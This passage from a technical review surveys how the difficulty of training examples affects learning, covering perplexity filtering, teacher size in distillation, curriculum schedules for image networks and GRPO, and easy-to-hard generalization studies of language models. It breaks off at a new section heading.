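These results assume that the selector knows the true boundary. If its boundary is tilted, an example it finds easy may be weak evidence of where the true boundary lies, and the best share to keep rises. By Dohmatob's condition for the threshold, keeping everything is best once the tilt reaches 30 degrees. At that tilt the selector gets one in six examples wrong, so selecting by confidence helps only when its error rate is lower. The cat-and-dog selector trained for two epochs got about one in three wrong, but its filter could also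 use the true labels.

### Smaller budgets in distillation

In *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers*, Park, Yeom and Lee (2026) found a similar shift in knowledge distillation, where a student learns to match the probabilities a teacher gives to every class instead of learning only the correct label. They scored each image by a small teacher's confidence in the image's given label, split the images into easy, medium and hard groups, and compared each group with a random selection of the same size.

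When the student could train on most of the data, the hard images gave the largest gain. As the share of data shrank, the medium images became the best choice, and then the easy ones. Park and colleagues explain this much as Sorscher and colleagues do. A large sample already covers the typical images of each class, so difficult images add detail, but a small sample full of difficult images may not show what the class normally looks like.

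Their results also support the view that easy images can be redundant. Within a group of images of similar difficulty, they compared choosing images for which the small teacher's outputs varied with choosing images for which its outputs were nearly the same. When they kept only a small part of the data, choosing varied images raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points over a random choice from the group, and choosing similar ones lowered it by up to 2.1 points. When they kept half the data, the choice made almost no difference.

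A small budget also changed which teacher was best. On a random tenth of CIFAR-100, a student reached 62.5% accuracy with a small teacher and 46.9% with a large one, although the large teacher was more accurate (79.7% against 67.4%). The small teacher spreads more probability over related classes, such as pears and oranges, so the student learns about several classes from each image. To separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the ranking, Park and colleagues kept the large teacher's ranking of the classes but gave its top class the small teacher's highest probability, its second class the next highest, and so on. This raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Using the small teacher's ranking with the large teacher's probabilities raised it by 3.8.

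### Filtering text by perplexity

Language models train on so much text that the rule for plentiful data should apply to them, at least in their first and longest stage of training. The usual score for text is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

where a token is a word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 10 means that the selector is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text with a low perplexity is easy for the selector.

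In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked 7.6 billion tokens of web text and trained models of 124 million parameters on the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking. They kept between 10% and 70% of the text, and compared these models with ones trained on random subsets and on the full collection. The easiest part was never the best, and the middle part usually was. With the best selector, a model trained on the middle half had a test perplexity only about 1% lower than one trained on everything, and the middle 30% did nearly as well. This selector's middle subsets also beat random subsets of every size. However, the selector had 52 billion parameters, far more than the models trained on its selections, so the result doesn't show whether a weak model can select data for a stronger one.

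In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a weak model, with 125 million parameters, to select training text for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They tried keeping text of low, medium or high perplexity from two collections. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, which combines many kinds of curated text. For Dolma, which is mostly web pages, keeping the middle half worked best. On 33 question-answering tasks, scored so that guessing gives 0, selection raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 18.6 to 20.7 on the Pile and from 19.2 to 19.8 on Dolma.

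The control models trained on the same number of tokens from the unfiltered collection. This is close to training on a random subset of equal size, because the models saw only part of either collection. But Ankner and colleagues reported the best of several settings, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would on a fresh test. On Dolma, the smaller model's gain also shrank from 1.5 to 0.8 points when it trained for five times as long.

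The middle half probably did better on Dolma because of its web text. The hardest web pages are likely to include garbled text and lists of numbers, which are hard to predict, and a model learns little from them. In a curated collection, high perplexity more often indicates unusual but meaningful text. Keeping the hard half of the Pile didn't help with everything, however. It lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on symbolic problems from 4.9 to 2.9.

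Ankner and colleagues also found that filtering could raise a model's perplexity on unfiltered test text while improving its answers to questions. That text contains the kind of easy passages the filter removed, and a model that has seen fewer of them predicts them less well. Marion and colleagues relied mainly on perplexity on such text, so they may have underestimated the value of harder text.

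### Superfiltering

Instruction tuning, a later stage of training, teaches a language model to respond to requests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to choose instruction data for LLaMA2 models of 7 and 13 billion. GPT-2 got no training on the instructions. The score for each response is

difficulty = perplexity with the instruction / perplexity without it

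Suppose GPT-2 gives a response a perplexity of 20 on its own. If the instruction lowers this to 4, the score is 0.2, and the response is easy because the instruction largely determines it. If the instruction lowers it only to 18, the score is 0.9. If the instruction raises it to 25, the score is 1.25, so the response is less likely with the instruction than without it and may not fit the instruction. Li and colleagues keep the examples with the highest scores below 1, which selects hard examples but excludes those most likely to be bad.

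They kept 5%, 10% or 15% of a set of 52,000 instructions. With GPT-4 as the judge, the models trained on these selections won more comparisons than they lost against models trained on the full set. This doesn't show how much of the gain comes from how the examples were chosen, because a random 5% might also do well if the model already has most of the skills and mainly needs to learn the format of a response.

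GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B ranked the instructions similarly, with a correlation of 0.68, but their top 5% had only 28% of examples in common (chance would give 5%). On another version of the dataset, the overlap with LLaMA2-7B's top 5% was 24% for the small GPT-2 and 18% for a GPT-2 model with twelve times as many parameters. The weak selector is therefore better at telling easy instructions from hard ones in general than at finding the particular few a stronger model would choose.

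## Easy examples first, the rest later

When a selector discards part of a dataset, the main model can't learn from that part. A curriculum avoids this by starting with the easy examples and adding the others later. Because the model eventually trains on everything, any benefit has to come from the order. Some researchers have reported clear gains from this approach, while others have reported none.

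### Scoring and pacing

Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, ranked images by difficulty using a large network already trained on a different task. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of the network's second-to-last layer and treated the images on which the classifier was most confident as the easiest. This selector was therefore stronger than the networks it chose images for, the smallest of which had 4,557 parameters.

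A curriculum also needs a schedule. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, wrote theirs as a pacing function, which gives the number of examples available at training step i:

g(i) = min(s · c^⌊i/m⌋, 1) · N

Here N is the size of the dataset, s is the share available at the start, and the available set grows by a factor of c every m steps (the brackets mean rounding down). Each batch is a random, class-balanced sample of the g(i) easiest examples. With 2,500 images, s = 0.1, c = 2 and m = 100, the network trains on the easiest 250 images for the first 100 steps, then on the easiest 500, 1,000 and 2,000 for 100 steps each, and on all 2,500 from step 400.

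In the 2018 experiments, networks trained with a curriculum always learned faster at first, but they didn't always end up more accurate. On five similar classes of small mammals, a network with 1.2 million parameters reached the same final accuracy with or without a curriculum, while the network with 4,557 parameters ended up more accurate with one. The gain in final accuracy was also larger for similar animals than for five classes that are easy to tell apart, such as camels and clocks.

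These gains might instead have come from the learning rate, which Weinshall and colleagues hadn't tuned. Training on a small set at the start has much the same effect as a higher learning rate (larger training steps). Hacohen and Weinshall repeated the small-mammals test 50 times with the learning rate tuned separately for each method, and the network still learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy with the curriculum. The same pacing with a random order did about as well as ordinary training, so the gain came from the ranking. They also found gains in five other tests, including on all of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although the gains were smaller with a larger network.

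Switching from the easiest images to the full dataset in one step worked about as well as adding harder images gradually, which suggests that most of the benefit comes early in training. Ranking images with a fully trained copy of the same network also worked. But ranking them by the network's current loss, as in self-paced learning, reduced accuracy below that of ordinary training, especially at the beginning. This suggests that curricula that rely on a very briefly trained selector may also do poorly.

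### Why easy examples could speed up learning

Weinshall and colleagues proved that easy examples speed up training in linear regression, where a model fits a straight line by minimizing squared error. They define an example's difficulty Ψ as its distance from the best possible line, and assume that it is equally likely to lie above or below. In the simplest case, with one weight and an input of 1, let λ be the distance between the current weight and the best one, and η the learning rate. After one training step, the expected squared distance is

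(1 − 2η)²·λ² + 4η²·Ψ²

The first term is the progress any example brings, and the second is a penalty for difficulty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, an example of difficulty 0 reduces the squared distance from 1 to 0.64, and one of difficulty 1 reduces it to 0.68.

The penalty doesn't depend on the model's distance from the best line, so it matters most relative to that distance near the end of training. At λ = 0.1, the easy example reduces the squared distance from 0.01 to 0.0064, while the hard one raises it to 0.0464. The theorem therefore favors easy examples at every stage, so it doesn't explain why they should come first. It also treats difficulty as pure noise, which leaves the model nothing extra to learn from hard examples.

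The better evidence for putting easy examples first comes from image networks. Weinshall and colleagues compared the gradient from batches of 100 images with the gradient from the whole training set. At the start of training, gradients from the easiest images pointed much closer to the full-set gradient than those from the hardest images. The difference shrank after ten epochs and was insignificant after 20.

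They also showed that under some conditions, when examples are equally difficult, those with a higher current loss bring faster progress. The most useful example would then be one that will be easy for the finished model but that the current model still gets wrong. Self-paced learning ranks such an example as hard, which may be why it did so badly in Hacohen and Weinshall's test.

### When the order made no difference

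In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) ran a much larger comparison, with more than 25,000 models in total. They ranked each image by how reliably networks trained without it could classify it. They then trained a ResNet-50 with every combination of 180 pacing functions and three orders (easy first, hard first and random), running each combination three times for the equivalent of 100 epochs.

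With so many schedules, some will beat ordinary training by luck. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues ran ordinary training 540 times, split the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the best group's average as the baseline. No order beat it by a statistically significant margin on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the schedule with the best average used a random order.

One reason may be that networks learn the easy images first anyway. Wu and colleagues found that an easy-first schedule hardly changed the order in which the networks learned the images. Only the hard-first schedule changed it, and that brought no gain either.

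This doesn't necessarily contradict Hacohen and Weinshall, who also tuned ordinary training about as much as the curriculum. Their gains were smallest with the larger network, and in the 2018 experiments, the larger network showed no final gain on small mammals. A ResNet-50 is larger still and probably has enough capacity to learn these datasets in any order.

Easy-first training did help in two situations, one of which was when training was very short. On CIFAR-100, it made no difference at 17,600 steps, but it improved accuracy at 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data) and improved it more at 352 (about one pass). At 352 steps, random-order schedules that started with a small set of images also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a few images, whether or not they were easy.

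In the other situation, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels were random, and easy-first training did much better. But the best schedules at 20% and 60% never added the mislabeled images, which amounts to the small-loss rule. The gain there came from leaving data out rather than from the order. Results on two larger collections of food photographs, one of them with noisy labels, followed the same pattern.

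All of these image experiments used ordinary test sets, so they don't show whether an easy first phase makes a network rely more on shortcuts, or whether adding the counterexamples later undoes the effect.

### A few hundred steps for sparse networks

A very short first phase can matter more when the goal is to find a small network inside a large one. Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, studied a procedure with three steps:

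1. Train the full network for t steps and save its weights.
2. Train it to the end, remove the 20% of weights closest to zero, and reset the remaining ones to their saved values.
3. Repeat step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it to the end.

Eight rounds of pruning leave 16.8% of the weights. If t is 0, the saved weights are the random starting values, and the small network's accuracy falls quickly as more weights are removed. On CIFAR-10, the small network matched the full one when the weights were saved after 400 steps on all the data, but not when they were saved after 200.

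A first phase of 200 steps was enough when it used only the easiest images. On CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar photographs, using the easiest images shortened the phase from 800 steps to 400. The hardest images did worse than random ones, and on CIFAR-10 they were little better than no first phase. When Paul and colleagues randomized half of the labels during this phase, training on all the data was no better than skipping it. Training on the easiest images still worked, because few of them had wrong labels.

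The procedure doesn't save any computing time. To rank the CIFAR-10 images, Paul and colleagues trained ten networks for 7,800 steps each, but the ranking shortened the first phase by only 200 steps. The easiest images also gave the worst results of any selection when used for learning-rate warmup, another early phase of training, in which the step size starts small and gradually grows. Paul and colleagues suspect this is because warmup takes up a much larger share of training.

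### Ordering reasoning problems

For language models, difficulty can be defined by the structure of a problem, without a selector. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) generated word problems that require either a chain of calculations or the sum of a list of numbers, and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They trained models on easier problems and tested them on harder ones. For the chained problems, they trained on one to five steps and tested on up to 18.

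They compared a random mix of all the training levels with four schedules, two easy-first and two hard-first, each with the same number of training updates. The training methods included imitation of worked solutions and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program grades them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

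The table gives accuracy on the hardest test problems, which are chains of 11 to 18 steps and lists of 16 to 19 numbers. The easy-first schedule here trains on one level at a time.

| Model and problem type | Before training | GRPO, random mix | GRPO, easy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B, chains | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama3.2-3B, chains | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, chains | 20% | 28% | 30% |
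| Qwen3-1.7B, chains | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Llama3.2-1B, lists | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama3.2-3B, lists | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, lists | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Each figure is based on roughly 500 to 1,000 test problems, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The other schedules made no consistent difference either, nor did the order in which models imitated worked solutions. Mordig and colleagues suggest that the order would matter little if models learned surface patterns instead of the rules. That explanation fits poorly with the result for Llama3.2-3B, which solved 87% of the longest chains after training on chains of at most five steps.

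### Whether hard problems earn any reward

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all the answers in a group get the same score. Suppose the model writes eight answers and each has a 1% chance of being right. All eight will be wrong 92% of the time. If each answer has a 40% chance, all eight will be wrong less than 2% of the time. An easy first phase could therefore be essential when the model can't solve the hard problems at all.

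Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, tested such a case. They sorted problems into four groups, from trivial to hard, and trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the model at first solved 4% of the trivial problems and none of the others. After training on hard problems alone, it scored 0% on every group.

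Their main schedule shifts gradually from one group to the next. With the groups numbered from 0 to 3, the chance of drawing a problem from group k at step t of T is proportional to

exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²), where x = 3·(t/T)^β

The focus x moves from the trivial group to the hard one during training. The parameter σ sets how widely training spreads around x, and a small β moves x quickly past the easier groups. With β and σ both at 0.5, 88% of the training problems are trivial at the start, and x reaches the easy group after 11% of training and the medium group after 44%.

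The table shows accuracy on the hard group for Blocksworld, Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and MATH (competition problems). The mix has two figures for Blocksworld because Parashar and colleagues report both.

| Training with GRPO | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Random mix of all groups | 21.1% or 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
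| One group at a time, easy first | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Gradual, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Gradual, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gradual, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

The best gradual schedule beat the random mix on all three tasks, by a wide margin on Countdown and a small one on MATH. But the settings that worked best on Blocksworld gave almost no gain on Countdown, and those that worked best on Countdown did worse than the mix on Blocksworld. The headline results use the best of three settings for each task, which is the kind of advantage that Wu and colleagues corrected for.

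On Blocksworld, including easy problems mattered more than the order of the problems. The random mix also contains trivial problems, so the model earns some reward from the beginning. As it improves, it starts to solve harder problems and learn from those too. The mix can therefore act as a curriculum without anyone scheduling it. This probably also happened in Mordig and colleagues' experiments. Before training, Llama3.2-1B could correctly add up 59% of the lists of up to six numbers but only 4% of the lists of ten. The random mix and the easy-first schedule both raised its accuracy on lists of ten to 94%.

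*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) supports this explanation. Adding easier problems to the training mix, without any schedule, let a model learn a task on which it had earned no reward. Very easy problems didn't help, though, so the added problems have to be close enough to the hard ones for the skill to carry over.

Whether a curriculum seems to work also depends on what it is compared with. Parashar and colleagues prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training on the hard task alone. In their three-stage example, the whole curriculum needs 1.77 times as many samples as its last stage, so it uses fewer samples if direct training needs more than that. The proof doesn't cover training on a random mix. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) compares a staged curriculum with training only on medium problems, and reports that the curriculum did better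 when the test problems were moderately harder.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training with a uniform mix. Each order favored the logic problems that came last, and neither did as well overall as the mix. Models may partly forget the early stages, as Parashar and colleagues' Qwen model seems to have done. After training on one group at a time, it solved 46% of the trivial Blocksworld problems, compared with 98% after the random mix.

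An easy first phase can also teach a method that works only on the easiest problems. With the same strict schedule, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters finished training able to solve 100% of the trivial Blocksworld problems but none of the easy, medium or hard ones, although those filled the rest of its training. With the random mix, it solved 100% of the easy problems and 38.9% of the hard ones. Parashar and colleagues warn that a model can settle on short, simple answers that earn reward on trivial problems. If those answers earn no reward on the next group and the model no longer tries anything else, the later stages have nothing to reinforce.

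## From easy questions to hard ones in language models

A curriculum eventually adds hard examples, but sometimes no hard examples have reliable answers. Only experts can label a graduate-level physics question, and even they often get it wrong. A model may then have to train on easy questions alone. Researchers call its performance on hard questions after this training easy-to-hard generalization. Two studies of language models reached nearly opposite conclusions about it, even though they used some of the same datasets.

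### Easy examples for hard exams

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used models that had already learned from a very large amount of text, mainly Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They divided four sets of questions by difficulty:

- ARC, with 4,521 multiple-choice science questions from US schools
- part of MMLU, with 1,746 high school and college questions in mathematics, science and computing
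- StrategyQA, with 2,290 yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts
- GSM8K, with 8,792 grade-school word problems

Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways, although no dataset had all seven measures. Six reflect what people find hard: the school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking a question requires (from remembering to evaluating), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on the loss of weaker models. They trained four models with about 7 billion parameters on 5 to 900 examples, then averaged the probability the models gave to the correct answer. For the prompting experiments, they used these models without extra training. This measure works like the selectors in earlier sections, and it correlates only weakly with most of the human measures.

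They then adapted the large model to either easy or hard questions in three ways. First, they prompted it with eight or ten solved questions before the test question, which left its parameters unchanged. Second, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each possible answer from the model's internal activations. Third, they lightly fine-tuned the model by training a small set of added parameters. The probe and fine-tuning used only 160 examples, because the easy and hard training sets had to be the same size for a fair comparison and enough hard questions had to remain for testing.

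The main result is the share of the supervision gap recovered:

share = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the examples used for fitting, and "Unsupervised" refers to the model without examples. If the model scores 50% without examples, 57% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples recover 7 of the 10 points gained from hard ones, or 70%.

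The table shows the results for prompting, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset and measure | Easy | Hard | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 3–5 | 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC, kind of thinking | levels 1–2 | levels 4–5 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU, level | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% ± 93 |
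| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% ± 60 |

Easy examples recovered most of the gap in every row. The ARC results are much more certain than the last three, which have very wide intervals. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the data don't rule out that easy examples recovered nothing. The gap is often small, which makes the share recovered unstable. On the whole MMLU set, ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. With that gap of 8.5 points, an error of two points in one accuracy changes the share by about a quarter.

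The share also stayed high when Hase and colleagues used the loss-based measure. On MMLU, it was close to 100% for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The share fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, high school examples worked about as well as college examples, but eighth-grade examples recovered only 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

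Easy questions are also cheaper to label. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, and compared linear probes trained on data with the same total labeling cost. The probes trained on easy questions usually did better on the hard test because they had twice as many examples. Training on easy questions also gave better results on MMLU when 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones were labeled incorrectly.

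### Knowledge that was already there

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college chemistry. Hase and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the chemistry from its original training text, and that the easy examples elicit this knowledge, meaning that they get the model to use it. The classifiers in earlier sections had to learn much more of their task from the selected examples.

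A simpler explanation is that the examples only show the model how to format an answer. To test this, Hase and colleagues used prompts with trivial questions in the same format, such as how many legs a dog has. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples, which would not happen if only the format mattered. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hase estimated that the trivial prompts accounted for about half the effect of easy examples. Hase interpreted this to mean that the model needs one cue to answer truthfully and another to treat the question as, say, a biology question.

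In the interview, Hase also distinguished between tasks that people have good reason to think a model can do, where it only needs steering, and tasks that require it to do something truly new. The results are encouraging for the first kind. Hase and colleagues' experiments weren't designed to test the second, and earlier research on such tasks found that neural networks often fail to combine familiar skills in unfamiliar ways. The models may also have seen some of the test questions and their answers in their original training text, which Hase and colleagues couldn't check.

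### Ranking questions by how models answer them

A year later, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argued that studies like this one measure the wrong kind of difficulty, since questions that people find hard may be easy for a model. They collected the answers that language models on a public leaderboard had given to six sets of questions, with 4,354 to 5,870 models per set. The sets were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MATH (competition problems), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries, with questions about them).

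To turn these answers into difficulty scores, they used item response theory, which testing organizations use for school and university exams. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is the ability of the language model and β is the difficulty of the question. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3.

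Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 2, and only one of them answers a certain question correctly. The best estimate of β is the value at which the formula predicts one correct answer in total. This value is 1.24, which gives the models a 10%, 22% and 68% chance of answering correctly. If two of the models had been right, the estimate would be −0.64. In practice the abilities are unknown too, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the answers.

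The Rasch model's estimate of a question's difficulty depends on how many models answered it correctly, not on which ones. When every model answers every question, it therefore ranks the questions in the same order as a count of wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues also tried more complicated versions, which allow for lucky guesses or for questions that separate strong models from weak ones especially well. Some of the results made little sense, such as when one version rated questions that no model had answered correctly as only moderately difficult.

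The Rasch ranking hardly changed when computed from only a random quarter of the models, with correlations of at least 0.998. Two newer models whose answers weren't used in the ranking also became steadily less accurate from the easiest questions to the hardest. Wrong labels don't seem to explain why the hardest questions are difficult, since Kordi and colleagues found only five mislabeled questions, or less than 4%, in the hardest tenth of GSM8K.

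### Training on one tenth at a time

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset by difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins. They used seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a fresh copy of each model on each bin for five epochs. They tested each copy on the other nine bins and subtracted the accuracy of the original model, which had received no examples. For each model and dataset, this gives a grid of changes in accuracy by training bin and test bin.

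Accuracy gains were largest when the training and test questions were about equally difficult. They shrank as the gap in difficulty grew in either direction, and some models ended up less accurate than before training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro did well on slightly harder questions but poorly on the harder half. On BBH, training the same model on the hardest questions lowered its accuracy on easy ones.

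The pattern varied by dataset and model family. On ARC, training made almost no difference in any part of the grid. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, but Llama models mostly didn't. All the MATH questions came from the highest of the dataset's five official levels, so even the "easy" bins are hard by ordinary standards.

### Why the conclusions differ

One reason is that the two groups called different questions easy. A third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is moving. It is in the hardest tenth for language models, and Llama 3 and Qwen models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A college question about classifying an enzyme is in the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro. Across most datasets and measures, Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between human and model difficulty.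 The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K.

A training set that is easy for people can therefore contain many questions that are hard for models. Suppose that 60% of third-grade questions and 40% of eighth-grade questions fall into the easier half for models. Ten third-grade examples would include four from the harder half, and ten eighth-grade examples would include six, so the two sets could plausibly work about equally well.

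This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also got good results with their loss-based measure. The width of their groups may matter here. They compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, and the two groups' average positions in the ranking are 70 percentage points apart. Kordi and colleagues trained on one narrow bin at a time, and their outermost bins are 90 points apart. Hase and colleagues also saw performance drop when they widened the gap, as in the third-grade experiment.

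The baselines differ too. Hase and colleagues divided the gain from easy examples by the gain from hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues reported the gain itself. If easy and hard examples both raise accuracy from 90.0% to 90.5%, the share recovered is 100%, but the gain is only half a percentage point. This could explain why, on ARC, one study found nearly complete recovery and the other almost no improvement. Kordi and colleagues' grid doesn't include the comparison needed to check this, because the diagonal, where the training and test bins are the same, is blank. Filling it in would require training on some questions from a bin and testing on others from that bin.

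How much easy examples can help also depends on the model. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model without instruction tuning. It solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems without examples and 56.2% with eight randomly chosen ones. Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning probably elicits much of the knowledge that examples would, so if easy examples work mainly by eliciting knowledge, they should help these models less.

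Finally, Kordi and colleagues trained their models much more. A bin of MMLU-Pro has about 1,200 questions, so with five epochs in batches of eight, they updated all of the model's parameters about 750 times. Hase and colleagues' fine-tuning usually made 12 updates to a small set of added parameters, and prompting made none. The longer training could have damaged skills the models already had, which would help explain why some scores fell below where they started.

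Training on a single bin could also teach a model shortcuts, though neither group tested for this. Nearly every model answers the questions in the easiest bin correctly, so any superficial rule that models share probably works on most of them. Most models get the questions in the hardest bin wrong, perhaps often because such a rule fails there. A model trained only on those questions could learn to avoid the answer the rule gives, which would hurt it on easy questions, where that answer is usually right. The results on BBH would fit this explanation, but they would also fit if training had simply damaged the model.

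### Larger plans than any in training

In 2026, researchers trained models on easier problems and tested them on harder ones of the same kind. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, used planning problems in which the model has to find the shortest time a task can take when some steps can happen at once. To mow a lawn, for example, a person gets out the mower (5 minutes), then checks the fuel (5 minutes) and the parts (15 minutes) at the same time, then starts the engine (5 minutes) and mows (60 minutes). The answer is 85 minutes, the total time of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another.

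Each problem corresponds to a graph in which the steps are points and the ordering rules are arrows. Lin and colleagues measured complexity by the total number of points and arrows. They trained Qwen models on 802 problems with a complexity of 14 or less and tested them on problems of every complexity, using four training methods:

- Plain fine-tuning shows the model only the question and the final answer.
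- Distillation uses step-by-step solutions from a larger model, keeping only those with the correct answer.
- Self-taught reasoning does the same with solutions the model writes itself, sometimes with the answer as a hint.
- GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method from the previous section, rewards the model's own correct answers.

Every method except plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on problems more complex than any in training, and GRPO did best. Accuracy still fell as complexity rose. The three successful methods all have the model produce its reasoning, so they can reinforce a procedure that also works on larger graphs. A final answer such as "85 minutes" gives little information about how to find it.

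But difficulty may have little to do with why plain fine-tuning failed. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems of all complexities. Plain fine-tuning reached only 23.6% accuracy after two epochs and 24.4% after four, while GRPO reached 69.8%. The easy-to-hard experiment also has no comparison with models trained on complex problems, so it doesn't show how much of the possible gain the easy problems supplied.

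The models' skills also depended more on a problem's format than on its size. Lin and colleagues wrote each problem in plain language, as a graph and as computer code. Training on graphs or code didn't reliably help with the plain-language versions, even though the solution method is the same. After training on graphs alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added up all the times in the plain-language problems, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn. A model can thus generalize to harder problems without learning a procedure it can use in other formats.

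### Leaving out the hardest mathematics problems

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained three small Qwen models with GRPO, either on the easy problems in MATH (levels 1 to 3) or on all five levels. The model with 0.5 billion parameters had an overall accuracy of 21.5% when trained on the easy problems and 18.7% when trained on all levels. The model with 1.5 billion scored 38.4% and 36.6% respectively, and the one with 3 billion scored about 47% either way.

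The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on hard problems when it trained only on easy ones. It solved 29.0% of level 4 problems and 14.9% of level 5 problems, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% after training on all levels. When Yadav and colleagues trained it on a random selection from all levels, equal in size to the easy set, it did worse than with the full dataset, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

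Their explanation is that a small model receives few rewards on hard problems, which makes training unstable. Some of the differences may be due to chance. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training only on levels 1 to 3 lowered accuracy on level 1 from 75.8% to 70.9%, even though training on easy problems should help most there. Levels 3 and 4 are also adjacent, so the results don't conflict with Kordi and colleagues' finding that training helps most on problems of similar difficulty.

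Yadav and colleagues expect the result to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more, which can solve more of the hard problems. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025), which Kordi and colleagues discuss, already reports the opposite pattern. In that paper, GRPO worked better on the hardest examples than on the full dataset. The most useful difficulty for GRPO probably depends on which problems the model can already solve some of the time.

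### When a teacher rates every step

Difficulty matters less if the model gets useful feedback on problems that it can't solve. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution, and a teacher model rates every token of it by

log p(teacher) − log p(student)

where p is the probability that each model gives to that token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the rating is 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the rating is −1.61, and training makes it less likely. The method doesn't use the correct answer at all.

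*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared training on 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher solved in all four of its attempts with training on 25,000 that it never solved. Students trained on either set, or on a random selection, reached almost the same accuracy on six mathematics tests. Li and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than the answers to particular problems. A teacher that fails to reach the right answer can still show how to set up an equation or check a result.

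They also trained students on two more extreme sets, one of grade-school problems from GSM8K and one of the hardest problems from the DeepMath collection. Training on either set gave more than 80% of the gain from BigMath, a broad mixture of problems, and the two results differed by less than two points. Both were generally somewhat worse than training on a BigMath sample of the same size. A range of difficulties therefore still seems to help, although BigMath may also be more varied in other ways.

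The choice of teacher mattered more than the difficulty of the problems. Students learned best from teachers that came from the same original model, even when another teacher was more accurate. With such a teacher, students trained on ordinary problems also improved on long problems that chain several questions together, nearly matching the teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student with a stronger but unrelated teacher barely improved on the long problems.

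## A teacher that has learned only from easy data

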